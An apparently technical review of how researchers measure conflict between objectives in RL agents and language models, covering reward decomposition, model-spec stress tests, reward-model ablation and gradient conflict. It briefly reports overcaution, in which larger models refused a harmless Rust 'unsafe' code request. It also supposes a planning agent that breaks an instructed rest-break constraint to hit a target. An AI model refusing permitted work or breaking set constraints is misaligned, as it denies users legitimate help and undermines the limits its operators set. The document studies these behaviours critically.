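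Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last row a reward difference explanation. They also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, because some agents have more than ten reward terms. Its first part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here breakage is enough, because its advantage of 5 is more than the total disadvantage of 3. The second part is the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every one of those advantages necessary. To find it, they leave out the smallest advantage in the first part and look for disadvantages that outweigh the rest. Breakage is the only advantage in the first part, so leaving it out leaves nothing to outweigh. A single disadvantage is then enough, and they choose the largest, speed. If the chosen action is better on every term, both parts are empty and there is no conflict between the two actions.

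A developer could measure conflict by comparing the chosen action with every alternative, term by term, in many states. The chosen action has the highest total value, so no alternative can be better on every term. If an alternative is better on some terms, there is a trade-off, and the differences show its size. Potential-based shaping doesn't distort this comparison, because it changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount.

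But the estimates assume that the robot returns to its usual policy after one action. They don't measure how fast a robot trained only for speed could be, so they may understate how much speed the whole policy gives up.

### Estimates that describe the wrong policy

Separate estimates can mislead if they don't describe the policy that the agent follows. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), updates each term's estimate as if the agent would pursue only that term from the next step on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in CliffWorld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. In the cell directly below the treasure, the best move was to step up and take it, which would have ended the episode. The HRA agent instead walked into a wall until time ran out.

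The agent kept waiting because its separate estimates were based on different future actions. The treasure estimate was calculated as if the agent would take the treasure at the next step, and the gold estimate as if it would go and collect gold. With a reward of 15 for the treasure and 10 for the gold, and ignoring the discount, taking the treasure was worth 15, but waiting appeared to be worth 15 + 10 = 25, and it appeared better again at the next step.

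Another method, drSARSA, learns the values of the policy used during training, which sometimes takes random actions to explore. Its estimates might, for example, overstate the danger of a path beside a cliff for the finished agent, which no longer moves at random.

Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend a third method, drQ, which finds the action with the best total in the next state, then updates every term using that action. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values for the optimal policy if the agent can store a separate value for every state and action. In CliffWorld, neural network versions of drQ and drSARSA learned the best policy, and their estimates came close to the true values.

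Some later work still uses HRA. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that an HRA agent learned a driving task about as well as an agent without separate reward terms. That result doesn't show that the explanations are accurate. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that even when HRA performs well, its estimates for the separate reward terms don't describe the policy it follows.

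*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists more studies that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies reward decomposition to a group of cooperating agents, and *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to actor-critic methods. In actor-critic methods a separate network, the actor, chooses the actions, so the decomposed value terms describe the critic's predictions and may not match the reasons for the actor's choice.

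Language models trained with group-relative methods have no critic to decompose. Researchers usually study these models' priorities by giving them requests in which two goals conflict.

### Forcing a choice between two values

Developers of language models often write a model specification, a document that describes how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests where the principles in such a document conflict.

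The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write a request for each pair that would require a trade-off. They then added two variants of each request, in which the user clearly leans towards one of the two values. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. In another, the user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios and analysed a varied subset of about 300,000.

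Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request and value, Claude 4 Opus first described seven kinds of response, from one that strongly opposes the value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6). It then matched each real response to one of these descriptions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used the descriptions because asking a model directly for a number gave inconsistent results.

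Disagreement is the larger of two standard deviations, one for the models' scores on each value. A result of 1.5 or more counts as high. Since a standard deviation can't exceed half the range, at least two of the responses must then differ by 3 points or more. More than 220,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 produced it across most of them.

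High disagreement is not the same as conflict between the values. Suppose three models respond to one request with these scores:

| Response | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

The standard deviations are 1.9 and 2.4, so disagreement is high, although response C fully serves both values. If all three models scored 6 and 0, disagreement would be zero, even if each model had sacrificed the second value because it had no alternative. One could look for conflict more directly by checking whether any response to a request scores well on both values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used the scores to look for faults in specifications.

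Three models judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. A response failed if at least two judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
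| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most relevant to conflict. If five very different responses all break the specification, perhaps no response could satisfy it. In one example, a user asked for information that could help research but also carried risks. Answering broke the safety rules, while refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions.

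But five failed responses don't prove that a sixth would fail, and the figures depend heavily on the judges. Each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses. In the scenarios with the highest disagreement among OpenAI's models, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time when a single judge's objection counted as a failure.

### What a refusal or a violation shows

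If an agent has to choose between two goals, its choice shows which one it prioritizes. But it shows a conflict between them only if no available action would have served both.

Some of the refusals that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found clearly fail this test. In one case, a user asked for code that used "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is a technical term for code that the compiler doesn't fully check. Several larger models refused, while their smaller versions answered. An answer would have been both helpful and harmless, so the models that refused misjudged the request.

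In other cases, a refusal doesn't reveal the model's own priorities. Claude 4 Opus refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology because Anthropic had added a classifier, a separate system that blocks requests it flags as dangerous.

Refusals can also differ in how well they serve helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some also suggested other ways to stay safe. A bare refusal was therefore less helpful than it needed to be. The two goals did conflict here, but less than a comparison of full compliance with a bare refusal would suggest.

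Researchers can test agents on longer tasks by giving them a performance target and a constraint that may conflict with it, then recording whether they break the constraint to reach the target. Suppose an agent has to plan delivery routes so that 95% of parcels arrive on time, and its instructions say that drivers must take their rest breaks. In 100 runs, a plan that includes all the breaks can reach 95%, but in another 100, the best such plan reaches only 88%.

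| Result | Target reachable with breaks | Target out of reach with breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the breaks and meets the target | 70 | 0 |
| Keeps the breaks and misses the target | 18 | 60 |
| Cuts the breaks | 12 | 40 |

In the second column of results, the agent has to give up something, and it puts the target first in 40 runs and the breaks first in 60. In the first column, it cuts the breaks in 12 runs although a plan existed that met both requirements. An overall violation rate of 52 in 200, or 26%, would combine these two different results.

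Even if a good plan exists, this agent may not have been able to find it. To check, the developers could repeat the 12 runs and tell the agent that the breaks are absolute. If the agent then meets both requirements, it could have avoided the conflict. If it keeps the breaks but misses the target, the conflict may come from its limited ability to plan.

Varying the size of the shortfall would also show how strong the priority is, which testing a single size would not. If the agent never cuts the breaks when keeping them lowers punctuality by 2 percentage points, but cuts them half the time when keeping them lowers it by 10, its choices imply roughly how much punctuality it will give up to keep the breaks.

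### Reward models trained on two objectives

Choices alone don't show whether a network handles two objectives with the same parts or separate ones. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) investigates this by looking inside reward models. A reward model helps train an agent rather than being the agent itself, but if it is trained on both objectives, it also has to choose between answers.

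One experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences with separate sections for helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers trained three reward models from each of six small language models, one on helpfulness, one on harmlessness and one on both. They repeated this with three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models. The largest base model, SmolLM2-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters.

On held-out pairs from the datasets they were trained on, the helpful reward models averaged 71.2% accuracy, the harmless ones 71.8% and the mixed ones 67.3%, so mixed training lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The drop ranged from 1 point for SmolLM2-1.7B to 6 points for the smallest model in the same family, but it did not shrink steadily as the GPT-2 models got larger.

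Contradictory preference labels don't explain this loss very well, because each pair came from only one section. A reward model could in principle recognise whether a prompt came from the helpfulness or harmlessness section and match the specialist on each. The loss looks more like interference in learning than an unavoidable trade-off, although some similar prompts may have opposing labels in the two sections.

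Tanwar and Atanasova also tested the reward models on 17 helpfulness tasks and eight harmlessness tasks from three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on some of them. The last two rows are simple averages over the tasks.

| Task | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, easy) | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| Spotting an answer to a slightly different request (LLMBar) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |
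| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Refusing harmful requests (XSTest) | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Answering requests that only sound harmful (XSTest) | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| All helpfulness tasks | 51.3 | 43.9 | 50.4 |
| All harmlessness tasks | 30.5 | 70.8 | 60.6 |

The mixed models scored about 1 point below the helpful models on helpfulness tasks and 10 points below the harmless models on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova take these results as evidence of tension between the objectives. But the mixed models also seem to have gained something, since they averaged 75% on the two XSTest tasks, while both specialists averaged about 52%. The harmless models were nearly perfect at preferring refusals because they preferred them almost everywhere, even where an answer was appropriate. A developer who wants a reward model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones would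 choose the mixed model.

The paper also defines behavioural retention as the share of cases the mixed model judged correctly, among those that at least one specialist judged correctly. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was above 0.9 for ordinary instruction-following and below 0.25 for some tasks with deceptively helpful answers.

Retention is a demanding measure when the specialists have opposite biases. If one always prefers a refusal and the other always prefers an answer, at least one of them is right in every case, although neither can tell the cases apart. The mixed model would have to be right in every case to reach full retention. Guessing at random between two answers would give a retention of about 0.5, so the averages are low, but part of the shortfall comes from the way the measure counts success.

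Even where the mixed models made the right choice, they usually gave the two answers more similar scores than the specialists did.

### What changing the neurons does

A neuron is a single unit in a network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Tanwar and Atanasova ranked the neurons in each reward model by their average activation on the data for its objective. They then ablated the top 10% (set their activations to zero) and repeated the tests.

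Ablating the selected neurons in the harmless models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful models, ablation lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons support their model's objective and suppress the other.

General damage from the ablation could produce the same pattern. Every task in the RewardBench benchmark offers two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Before the ablation, the harmless models preferred the right answer only 5.8% of the time when it was not a refusal, so anything that made them more random would raise that score. It rose to 32.8% after the ablation, while accuracy on requests that the models should refuse fell from 98.7% to 71.2%. Across the benchmark's 17 tasks, the two kinds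 of specialist give 34 results, and 33 of them moved closer to 50%. The exception went from 49.4% to 50.9%.

High average activation is also a loose criterion for finding neurons that serve a particular objective, because a neuron active on all English text could appear on both lists. Tanwar and Atanasova found that ablating the neurons they selected did more damage than ablating random ones, which shows that these neurons are important but not that they are specific to helpfulness or harmlessness.

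The two lists overlapped considerably. About 50% of the neurons on at least one list were on both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer.

They then ablated the shared neurons in the mixed models and, separately, the neurons on only one list. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons ablated | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
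|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Only on the harmlessness list | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Only on the helpfulness list | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly mattered most. This may be partly because there are more of them, since two equally long lists with this overlap have twice as many shared neurons as neurons found only on one of them.

The small average of −1.2 hides opposite effects on two kinds of task, which are probably the best evidence for neurons with a specific role. Ablating the neurons found only on the harmlessness list lowered accuracy on tasks where the model should refuse, by between 4 and 6 points on most of them, and raised it by 9.7 and 6.2 points on the two tasks where the model should answer. General damage doesn't explain this well, since accuracy on answering requests that only sound harmful, for example, rose from 62% to 69%, away from chance. These neurons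 therefore seem to favour refusals. Ablating the neurons found only on the helpfulness list had a weaker effect, mostly in the opposite direction.

In the last experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching, which replaces some activations in one network with those from another. They replaced the shared neurons' activations in a mixed model with those from the helpful specialist and, separately, with those from the harmless one. If both replacements changed accuracy on a task in the same direction, the result counted as +1. Opposite changes counted as −1, and no effect from either replacement counted as 0.

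The average for the shared neurons was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. The shared neurons therefore usually pushed the mixed model in opposite directions, depending on which specialist supplied their activations. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so the effect was at most slight. The harmlessness average is uncertain because it covers only eight tasks. A second random set, chosen for comparison with the neurons on only one list, averaged 0.00 on those eight tasks.

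Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that competition for the same neurons is a key cause of the mixed models' lower accuracy. The patching results support part of this conclusion by showing that the shared neurons carry different information in the two specialists. Showing that sharing causes the loss would require reducing the sharing and recovering the accuracy, which none of their interventions did. They suggest separating the two kinds of information as future work.

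### The angle between two reward terms

Researchers can compare directions in a reward model's final layer instead of looking for individual neurons. This layer produces a long list of numbers for each answer, and the reward model calculates its score from a weighted sum of them. *reward-lens*, Nadaf's (2026) software library for studying reward models, includes a tool that compares reward terms this way.

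For each term, the tool takes pairs of answers in which one is better on that term. It subtracts the final-layer numbers for the worse answer from those for the better one, averages the results over all the pairs, and scales the average to a length of 1. This gives a direction for the term. The tool then computes the cosine between each pair of directions and classifies it:

- above 0.5, the terms are aligned
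- between −0.2 and 0.2, they are orthogonal
- below −0.3, they are in conflict

Values in the gaps are classified by their sign. If positive values there count as aligned and negative ones as in conflict, the effective cut-offs are 0.2 and −0.2.

Nadaf credits the three categories to *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), by Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, but reports no experiment that tests the cut-offs. In trials on two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, the tool compared directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosines ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 for Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 for ArmoRM. The tool classified no pair as orthogonal or in conflict, so these trials don't show whether it would recognise a conflict.

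All the cosines may be positive because the better answers in the data have something in common, such as general quality. Suppose the first number in the final layer reflects general quality and the second reflects length. If the better answers for correctness differ from the worse ones by (2, 1) on average, and those for brevity by (2, −1), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, and the tool classifies the terms as aligned. With the general-quality component removed, the differences are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is −1. Using pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length or only in correctness would reduce this problem.

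The cosine can also indicate conflict between objectives that mostly agree. ArmoRM has 19 objectives, each with its own weights on the final-layer numbers, and the tool can compare these weights directly. Suppose two objectives have weights of (1, 3) and (1, −3), which gives a cosine of −0.8. If the two numbers vary independently between answers, with variances of 100 and 1, the objectives' scores have a correlation of 91/109, or about 0.83. The tool would classify the objectives as in conflict, although answers that score well on one usually score well on the other. As with the cosine between training gradients, the result depends on how the network happens to scale its numbers.

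Comparison with chance doesn't support the cut-offs either. The final layers of both reward models produce 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A value of 0.15, which the tool classifies as orthogonal, would be very unlikely for random directions. But the answers a reward model scores don't vary equally in all directions, so a better baseline would come from the model itself. As with gradients, a developer could estimate one term's direction twice, from separate halves of its pairs, and check how close the cosine between the two estimates is to 1. Randomly swapping which answer in a pair counts as better would show what cosine to expect when a term has no consistent direction.

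We would still need to check whether even a well-measured angle predicts anything about training, and the eight settings that Tsoi and Dönmez tested would be a useful start. If the cosine measures conflict, it should be lowest between helpfulness and shorter answers, which clearly traded off, and high between helpfulness and correctness or coherence.

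## Does conflict grow as an agent improves?

As the rewards rise during training, gradient conflict becomes more common in some runs and less common in others. In theory it should grow, because an agent that does badly on every objective can usually improve on all of them at once, while an agent on the Pareto front can't improve on one without losing on another.

### Two objectives with different best points

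Suppose a policy has two parameters, x and y. Its return on correctness is −[(x + 1)² + y²], which is highest at (−1, 0), and its return on brevity is −[(x − 1)² + y²], which is highest at (1, 0). For two objectives of this kind, *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (2018) proves that the policies on the front form the line segment between the two best points.

An agent starts at (0, 3), and training with equal weights moves it straight down to (0, 0). At height h, the correctness gradient is (−2, −2h) and the brevity gradient is (2, −2h). Their dot product is 4h² − 4 and each has a squared length of 4h² + 4, so their cosine is

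(h² − 1) / (h² + 1).

| Height h | Return on each objective | Gradient cosine | Random changes that help one objective and hurt the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −10 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −1.25 | −0.6 | 70% |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 100% |

The last column covers small random changes to the parameters, and equals the angle between the gradients divided by 180°.

Both returns rise all the way, so competence and gradient conflict increase together. The two gradients have the same downward part, of length 2h, and opposite sideways parts of length 2. Moving down improves both objectives but shrinks the shared downward part until only the opposite sideways parts remain.

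This also makes the last improvements hard to achieve. *Gradient-Based Multiobjective Optimization with Uncertainties* (2016) shows that the range of directions that improve every objective narrows near the Pareto front, and that errors in the gradients eventually make it impossible to guarantee that any such direction exists. At h = 0.1, the shared part has a length of only 0.2, so an error of that size in each gradient is enough to remove the guarantee.

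Conflict can appear suddenly. The dot product of the gradients at any point (x, y) is 4(x² + y² − 1), so they conflict exactly when the agent is inside the circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). If an agent starts at (3, 0) and heads for (0, 0), the cosine between the gradients is 1 until the agent reaches (1, 0) and −1 immediately afterwards. From (1, 0) to (0, 0), correctness rises from −4 to −1 while brevity falls from its peak of 0 to −1. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, accuracy also peaked and then fell, but the gradient cosines stayed mostly non-negative.

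### When the argument fails

Two objectives don't trade off if the same policy is best for both, and they trade off only slightly if their best policies are close together. For example, with best points at (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0), the gradients conflict only within 0.1 of the midpoint, where both returns are at least −0.04. An agent could therefore become almost perfect on both objectives without any gradient conflict. On the summarisation task where Lee and colleagues found little trade-off, the front stayed short however they sampled the objective weights during training.

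A reward with a maximum can also stop conflicting once the agent reaches that maximum. Suppose every policy within a distance of 2 from (1, 0) gets the full reward for brevity. The agent can then move to (−1, 0) and have the best possible return on both objectives. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, the format reward on the reviewing task rose from 1.492 to 1.499 in the first step and then stayed at or near its limit of 1.5. A reward that every answer receives in full can't conflict with another, but the model would still lose reward if it broke the format later.

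Training can also stall far from the front. Suppose a policy has a single parameter. Correctness has a low peak at −1 and a high one at 9, and brevity has a low peak at 1 and a high one at 11. Between −1 and 1 the gradients are exactly opposed, although a policy at 10 would be much better on both objectives. An agent stuck at 0 has the greatest possible gradient conflict and low competence. If it reached the slope leading up to the high peaks, the gradients would agree again. *Effective Front-Descent Algorithms with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that finding the true front isn't a reasonable goal for problems with multiple peaks. Its algorithms look instead for Pareto-stationary solutions that don't dominate one another.

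As an agent improves, it encounters different situations, which can change the measurements. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that has to balance while navigating. The gradients of the two objectives conflicted in 27.9% to 32.4% of updates, whether the robot's tilt was small, medium or large. But the balance gradient was 36.4 times as long as the navigation gradient when the tilt was small, and only 1.2 to 1.3 times as long otherwise. A robot that learns to balance presumably spends more time nearly upright, so balance may increasingly dominate its updates even if the conflict rate stays the same.

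### Conflict among sampled answers

A similar argument applies to the answers that a language model samples. In the earlier group of four answers, W scored 4 for correctness and 3 for brevity, X scored 3 and 1, Y scored 1 and 4, and Z scored 0 and 0. Suppose training gradually eliminates the worse answers.

| Answers the model still gives | Average correctness | Average brevity | Advantage-sign conflict rate | Pairwise conflict rate |
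|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| W, X, Y | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| W, Y | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| W | 4 | 3 | 0 | no pairs to count |

Both rates rise as the dominated answers disappear, because the remaining answers trade correctness against brevity. When the model settles on W, the measured conflict drops to zero because the model no longer writes Y, even though Y is still shorter and less correct than W. A successful run could therefore show rising conflict, falling conflict or one after the other, depending on when the researchers measure it.

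### Conflict over the course of training

Measured conflict rose during training in one image network and fell in one video network. *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) reports on a network that learned three tasks on indoor scenes. Its gradient conflict rate averaged 36.0% over all epochs and 39.9% over the second half, which implies about 32% in the first half. With PCGrad, which projects conflicts out of each update, the averages were almost the same, at 35.7% and 39.5%. In *TRINITY* (2026), a network for finding video highlights had negative cosines between its task gradients early in training, but these later settled near zero. The paper's interpretation is that the tasks barely interfered with one another, though the gradients may instead have become small compared with the noise.

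For language models, Liu, Liu and colleagues tracked the share of sampled answers whose advantages had opposite signs. On tool calling, with rewards for correct calls and longer reasoning, this share started high and fell quickly for some base models, but stayed high longer or peaked later for others. On helpfulness and harmlessness, such answers persisted throughout training, yet the two scores tended to rise together in the training curves for Qwen2.5-7B.

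The tasks probably differ because the length reward has a maximum, which the model earns by writing 512 words of reasoning. By the end of training, average length rewards were close to that maximum with every method. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from reward models, so two answers rarely get exactly the same score, and even a tiny difference can produce advantages of opposite signs.

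Xu and colleagues found that conflict fell as rewards rose. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on tool calling with three rewards and measured the advantage-sign rate and the pairwise rate. With their method, GPDPO, both rates fell faster and ended lower than with GRPO, GDPO or GD²PO. The correctness reward, on a scale from −3 to 3, averaged 1.63 with GPDPO over the last 50 of 200 steps, compared with 1.42 with GRPO and 1.40 with GD²PO.

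Their counts for GD²PO also indicate the level of conflict. Each run produced 409,600 answers over 200 steps. The filter marked 35,937 of them (8.8%) as conflicting in the run with two rewards and 58,689 (14.3%) in the run with three. Both shares are far below the 50% or more expected if the rewards were unrelated and had no ties.

### Late conflicts in ORPG

The runs that best fit the geometric argument come from Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*. They trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on helpfulness and harmlessness and computed a separate gradient for each objective. They define conflict as a negative dot product between the two gradients in an update.

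Their method, ORPG, applies the same projection as PCGrad if the gradients conflict. If they don't, it reduces the dominance of the longer gradient, which Fang and colleagues call compatible coordination. This step turns the sum of the gradients partway towards the direction it would have if each gradient's length were replaced by its square root. For example, lengths of 9 and 1 would become 3 and 1. The update turns further towards that direction when the cosine is higher, and keeps the length of the original sum.

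Fang and colleagues also trained versions without one or both of these parts. The table gives the average cosine in three stages, the share of conflicting updates in the last stage, and the average training rewards over the last 20 steps.

| Version | Cosine, steps 1–33 | Cosine, steps 34–66 | Cosine, steps 67–100 | Late conflict rate | Late helpfulness | Late harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
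| Full ORPG | 0.661 | 0.584 | 0.265 | 19.1% | 1.522 | 2.005 |
| Coordination only | 0.661 | 0.576 | 0.398 | 12.5% | 1.492 | 1.999 |
| Projection only | 0.690 | 0.616 | 0.522 | 0% | 1.174 | 1.768 |
| Neither | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.523 | 0% | 1.153 | 1.737 |

No version had conflicting updates in the first 66 steps. The cosine fell in all four versions, and it fell most in the two with the highest rewards, which were also the only ones to encounter conflict. This would be expected if those two had come closer to the front. But four versions of one method are a small sample, and coordination changes the direction of training as well as its success, so it may have led the model to a region where the gradients conflict more for some other reason.

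The advantages may offer further evidence of growing conflict. Fang and colleagues divide both objectives' advantages by the standard deviation of the summed scores. If the two scores vary equally, the typical size of a helpfulness advantage is 0.5 when they are perfectly correlated, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 0.85 when their correlation is −0.3. With full ORPG, this size rose from 0.49 in the first stage to 0.86 in the last, while without coordination it stayed near 0.5. Fang and colleagues interpret the rise as a stronger learning signal for helpfulness. It could also mean that answers scoring higher on helpfulness increasingly scored lower on harmlessness, although a wider spread in helpfulness scores alone would have a similar effect.

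### Why the results disagree

Liu, Liu and colleagues found persistent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, while Fang and colleagues recorded none for the first two-thirds of training. Both groups trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, but used different base models and definitions of conflict.

Both results could be correct, even for the same model. Suppose the two objectives' advantages follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. The advantages then have opposite signs for about 30% of answers. But each update averages over hundreds of answers, and the objectives agree on most of them. If the gradients for different answers are roughly perpendicular, the cosine between the two objectives' gradients is also about 0.6, so practically no update counts as conflicting.

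The amount of conflict measured also depends on which gradients are compared. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are rare in large-scale training of language models, but it counts a conflict only if a task's gradient opposes the combined gradient of all the tasks. In the example with two best points, the dot product of either gradient with their sum is 8h², which is never negative. By this definition, the agent could travel from (0, 3) to the front without any conflict, although the cosine between the two gradients falls to −1 on the way.

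The mean cosine can also be positive when many updates conflict. For the balancing robot, the mean over all updates was 0.211, which suggests weak agreement, but 30.4% of the updates had a negative cosine.

Some measures depend on the size of the updates as well as their direction. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) uses a "conflict norm", which adds up the strength of conflicts between the parameter changes for two tasks. This norm grew more slowly in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. The paper attributes this to advantages shrinking as training stabilises, which makes the updates smaller. If so, the directions of the two tasks' updates may be as opposed as before.

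Even the number of sampled answers affects the measured rate of conflict. When Liu, Liu and colleagues increased the group size from four to eight answers on helpfulness and harmlessness, they generally detected more conflict, yet the final scores improved. With GDPO, for example, the overall average rose from 5.600 to 5.698. If a later run uses larger groups than an earlier one, conflict could seem to have grown with competence when part of the change came from the measurement.

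The training method can also affect the conflict rate. Xu and colleagues present GPDPO's lower conflict rates as a sign that it reduces conflict, and they show that the model's answers changed. But GPDPO and GD²PO are both designed to favour answers on which the rewards agree, which can lower the rate without making the objectives easier to reconcile. ORPG changes how the gradients combine and does not filter the answers. It projected the gradients whenever they conflicted, but its conflict rate late in training was still higher than that of the version without projection.

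### What a falling conflict rate can mean

If the reward functions stay fixed, each answer keeps the same scores. The conflict rate among sampled answers can then fall only if the answers change or researchers group them differently. The next table shows three ways the rate can fall to zero for a model that again starts with W, X, Y and Z.

| | Correctness and brevity of the four answers | Advantage-sign conflict rate | Average correctness | Average brevity |
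|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4, 3 / 3, 1 / 1, 4 / 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Trade-off resolved | 4, 4 / 4, 4 / 3, 3 / 3, 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correctness abandoned | 0, 4 / 0, 4 / 0, 3 / 0, 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Variety lost | 2, 2 / 2, 2 / 2, 2 / 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Measuring the average return on each objective with new prompts shows whether the model has stopped optimizing for one of them. If correctness is well below its starting value, the absence of conflict is not evidence of improvement.

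Researchers can detect a loss of variety by measuring how much each reward varies within a group, or by measuring the policy's entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible outputs. Loss of variety doesn't always lower the conflict rate. If reward models score four nearly identical answers, small differences in wording may decide the signs of the advantages. The rate can then approach 0.5, which would look like growing conflict.

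Good averages still don't prove that the model has resolved the trade-off, since a model that writes only W also does well on both objectives. A more direct test is to change the weights slightly and continue training. In the example with two best points, raising the weight on brevity from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the best policy from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0). Brevity rises from −1 to −0.64 and correctness falls from −1 to −1.44, so the trade-off remains. If several such changes improved one objective without hurting the other, then either the two conflict less than the gradients suggested or the original policy was not on the front.

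The rates did not fall under GPDPO because the model had abandoned an objective, since Xu and colleagues report that all three rewards were higher than with GD²PO. Entropy was also slightly higher, at 0.080 against 0.072, so GPDPO did not lower conflict relative to GD²PO by making the outputs less varied. But these entropies were compared late in training, so they don't show how much variety each model had lost since the start.

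Saturation probably explains part of the fall in the conflict rate. Over the last 50 steps, the format reward averaged 0.957 out of 1 and the length reward 0.991, which means that in many groups these rewards must have varied little or not at all. Recalculating the conflict rate only for groups in which at least two rewards still varied would help to separate saturation from other causes. If that rate stayed level while the overall rate fell, the fall would be due to rewards no longer varying, rather than to the model getting better at combining objectives that still competed.

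## Do more competent agents have less conflict?

There is little evidence that more competent agents have less conflict among their objectives. They often score higher on two objectives at once, but this doesn't show less conflict, because every agent may still have to give up some of one objective to gain on the other.

### Ability and share

Suppose each agent has an ability R and devotes a share p of it to correctness and the rest to brevity, so it scores Rp on correctness and R(1 − p) on brevity. An agent with ability 10 can score 5 and 5, 6 and 4, or 7 and 3, losing a point of brevity for each point of correctness it gains. An agent with ability 14 has the same one-for-one tradeoff, but it can score 7 and 7, which beats 5 and 5 on both objectives.

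If ability and share are independent, the covariance between the two scores across a group of agents is

p̄(1 − p̄)σ_R² − σ_p²(R̄² + σ_R²),

where R̄ and p̄ are averages and σ_R and σ_p are standard deviations. Differences in ability move both scores in the same direction and make the covariance more positive. Differences in share move the scores in opposite directions and make it more negative. The table shows the results for an average ability of 10 and an average share of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the share.

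| Standard deviation of ability | Covariance of the two scores | Correlation of the two scores | Correlation of either score with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.76 | −0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 3 | +1.16 | +0.35 | 0.82 |

The agents in all three groups face the same trade-off. An analyst who saw only the scores would report conflict in the first group, no relationship in the second and harmony in the third.

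Van Noordwijk and de Jong published this model in 1986 to explain why the animals that lay the most eggs often also live longest, even though an animal that spends more energy on eggs should have less left for survival. Biologists call it the Y-model because a single supply of resources forks into two uses. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* (Beckerman, de Roij and colleagues, 2013) summarises its prediction that a trade-off shows up across individuals only if they differ more in how they allocate resources than in how much they acquire.

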